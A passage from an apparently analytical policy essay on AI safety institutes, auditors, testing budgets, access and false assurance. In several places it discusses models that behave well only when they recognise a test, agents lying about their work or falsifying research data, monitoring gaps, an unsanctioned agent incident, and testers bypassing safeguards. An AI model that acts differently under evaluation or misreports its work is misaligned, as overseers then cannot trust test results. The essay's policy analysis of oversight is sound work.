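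No published account appears to credit an institute's test with delaying or cancelling a release. In the clearest case of a cancelled release, OpenAI based its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on its own tests. The American restrictions on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 may be an exception, but it isn't clear that CAISI discovered the weakness that led to them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI tested it. That may have been reasonable, since AISI tested the model without the filters that the public version has, but outsiders don't know how much weight OpenAI gave the result.

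Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, considers an organisation accountable if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Rost rates the American Food and Drug Administration as strong on all three for medical devices that use AI, because it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls or withdraw its approval. The rating is one analyst's judgement, and most of those devices are far simpler than a frontier model. Still, the comparison shows that AISI lacks the power to impose consequences, though it can see some of what developers do and ask them to explain it.

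AISI's work can be useful even if few releases are delayed. A company that can repair a fault in a day has no need to delay, and some companies may have changed their plans privately after hearing from AISI. Findings can also influence ministers, as when the Prime Minister's plan for a Cabinet committee on AI followed AISI's November 2026 letter within a day.

The government could make this easier to judge. DSIT's annual report has a single key indicator for its goal of "technology you can trust", which is the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That number would be the same if AISI had found nothing all year. AISI could instead publish how many serious faults it found, how many the developers fixed before release, and how long the repairs took, without describing any of the faults.

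So far, there is good evidence that test findings lead to fixes, but very little evidence that they affect whether a company releases a model. Advocates who want public money to prevent dangerous releases therefore have to argue for more than testing.

### Non-profits, private auditors and the state

Governments could leave this work to groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test frontier models. Their record on alignment is at least as good as any institute's. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, and Apollo tested whether GPT-6 Astra falsified research data.

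Their weakness is that they depend heavily on the companies they examine. METR, for example, depended on OpenAI for the terms of its investigation and for free use of OpenAI's models. AISI also needs a company's permission, but it doesn't need donors and can work with secret information. Anthropic says that government testers bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of likely attackers. That expertise is more useful for judging whether a model could help a hostile state attack a power network than for judging whether a coding agent lies about its work.

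Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and under the White House accord of September 2026, each company picks its own auditor. An auditor who gives an unfavorable verdict risks losing next year's fee. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and many of the top ratings turned out to be badly wrong.

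Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 tried to deal with parts of this. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That would help against dishonest auditors, but not much against honest ones who are reluctant to upset a client. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get some legal protection in injury lawsuits. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

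A public tester could make private audits more reliable by repeating some of them. Suppose an institute secretly repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random. An auditor who cuts corners on 20 audits then has a chance of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

of having at least one of them rechecked. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it did all the audits itself, though it would need the same access to the models as the auditors had.

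There may soon be many more audits to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a British government estimate that the country's AI assurance industry, which tests and certifies AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The industry is now worth a little over £1 billion. The government wants the industry to grow, so its estimate may well be too high. But if private firms can do routine testing, public money would be better spent on work they can't do.

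State testers have failings too, as AISI's accident in July 2026 showed. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI believes active monitoring would have revealed the agents' behaviour sooner. An evaluator would have criticised a company for the same gap. Politicians can also interfere with a public tester in ways they can't with a non-profit, and the White House's growing control over the American centre makes this a practical worry.

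The state is clearly better placed to run tests that need secret information, such as those on weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Its advantage in checking alignment is smaller, and the best argument for a public tester there is that the developer doesn't pay it and can't replace it with a friendlier one. A government that wants alignment checked quickly might do well to fund METR or Apollo alongside its own institute, as long as the grant doesn't depend on their findings.

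### Whether money is the limit

A thought experiment helps to separate the effects of money and access. Suppose companies finish ten important models in a year and let an institute test eight of them, and the institute can afford 30,000 test runs on each. Parliament can either double the institute's budget or give it a legal right to test all ten models. For simplicity, assume that the budget pays only for runs and that every run costs the same.

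| | Double the budget, no legal right | Same budget, legal right |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 8 | 10 |
| Runs on each model | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate if every run is clean | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| The same bound if the model behaves well in the 99% of runs it recognises as tests | 1 in 200 | 1 in 80 |

The richer institute learns more about eight models and nothing about the other two. If those two come from minor companies and can do little damage, the extra money may be the better choice. But companies and governments have the strongest reasons to hold back the most capable models, as happened with Claude Mythos 5.1. If one of the missing models misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, the institute with a legal right should see this about 24 times, while the richer one will never see it.

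This advantage largely disappears if the model recognises 99% of the runs as tests. Only about 240 of the 24,000 runs then reveal how it behaves in real use, and the institute has a 79% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Neither more money for the same tests nor a right of access solves this. But if researchers could make the tests realistic enough that the model recognised only 90% of them, ten times as many runs would reveal how it behaves in real use, whereas doubling the number of runs would only double that figure.

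The claim that money is the main limit is therefore the weakest of the five. An institute can also learn more from a given number of test runs. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are already precise enough.

In 2025 and 2026, the quality of access made a large difference to what testers found. Anthropic says that deeper access helped testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and that live scores from its filters let them refine their attacks. A law that guaranteed only the use of a finished chatbot would give AISI less access than Anthropic has offered voluntarily. Money allocated to AI also isn't always spent on time. DSIT's AI group underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million in 2025/26 because of a supercomputer project. That project is separate from AISI's testing, but the underspend equals about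 a third of AISI's budget for that year.

Research on better tests, investigations of serious incidents, and searches for rare behaviour in long agent tasks all need more money. Research on better tests may be the best use of any increase. The Alignment Project will distribute up to £27 million, according to Narayan, but the money comes from a group of funders and is meant to cover many separate research problems.

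Embedded evaluators would be cheap. If four worked at each of six companies, and each cost £130,000 a year including pension and employer's taxes, the total for all 24 would be about £3.1 million, or 5% of AISI's planned annual budget. Finding 24 qualified people and getting the companies to admit them would be harder than funding them.

A larger budget alone can't make up for all of this. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares AISI's extra £120 million with Anthropic's operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. The increase is about 1.3% of that. AISI can check a developer's work without matching its spending, but it must choose carefully what to fund. More money is easiest to justify for research on better methods, and for testing where the government has already secured access. Spending more to run today's tests on whichever models companies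 choose to share would do much less.

### False assurance

A government test could make people less safe if they trust the result too much. For example, a bank's payment agent might make a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 payments. The bank's staff check each payment and catch 90% of the mistakes, so one payment in 10,000 goes wrong. A government tester then finds a fault, the developer repairs it, and the agent makes half as many mistakes. If the bank is so reassured that it stops checking, one payment in 2,000 will go wrong, five times as many as before.

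Companies have reason to encourage this kind of trust. OpenAI lists building "accountability and trust in our systems" among the benefits of outside testing. A reader who learns that two governments examined a product may assume they approved it, when they had looked for particular weaknesses over a limited time and found some.

The methods can't support much reassurance. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes a report in which AISI found that safeguards had improved but that its testers could still bypass them in every system they tried. Evidence of good alignment is weaker still, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rost argues, as a hypothesis, that ordinary oversight assumes the overseer can independently evaluate the system, and that this assumption fails as systems become more capable than the people checking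 them. The six cases compared can't show whether the problem is AI's growing ability or the immaturity of the newest institutions.

This objection applies more to certificates than to testing. A tester that reports specific faults gives people reasons to be careful, and the headline of AISI's post on GPT-6 Astra was not reassuring. From a certificate, a customer learns only that the model passed. Legal protection for certified models, as SB 813 proposed, would make an undeserved pass more harmful because the developer would also have less to fear from a lawsuit.

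An institute can reduce the danger by refusing to give an overall pass. It can publish what it tested, which version it used, how long it had access, and what it couldn't examine. Companies that mention the test in their publicity should have to link to that statement. Customers may still misunderstand, and a minister may call a model safe because AISI has looked at it. But without public testing, people would rely on developers' own assurances, which have the same faults, and developers have a stronger motive to call their models safe.

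### The burden on companies

Testing takes a developer's most skilled staff away from improving the product and from other safety work. During the busiest periods, Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes, and OpenAI met AISI about once a week and built special versions of its own systems for the tests.

Delay could cost much more. A company with yearly expenses of $12 billion spends about $920 million in four weeks, roughly the time that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A four-week test would cost the company far less than that, because nearly all its staff carry on with other work and it can run its own final checks in the meantime. But even a small fraction of $920 million would be a serious expense for a smaller developer, which is a good reason to limit compulsory testing to the most capable models.

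In return, OpenAI and Anthropic received free advice from specialists who found real weaknesses, and fixing a weakness before release is normally cheaper than fixing it after an attack. HM Treasury also argues that its security spending will give investors confidence and help businesses adopt AI. That is plausible, but the Treasury was announcing its own spending and gave no estimate of the effect. It was also describing the whole security package, most of which is unrelated to testing models.

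Taxpayers don't have to pay the whole cost of testing either. If five leading developers shared AISI's planned £60 million a year equally, each would pay £12 million, or about $16 million. For Anthropic, that would be a little over 0.1% of last year's operating expenses. A levy set by law, like the fees American nuclear operators pay their regulator, would also avoid the main problem with private audit fees, which is that a company can stop paying after a bad report.
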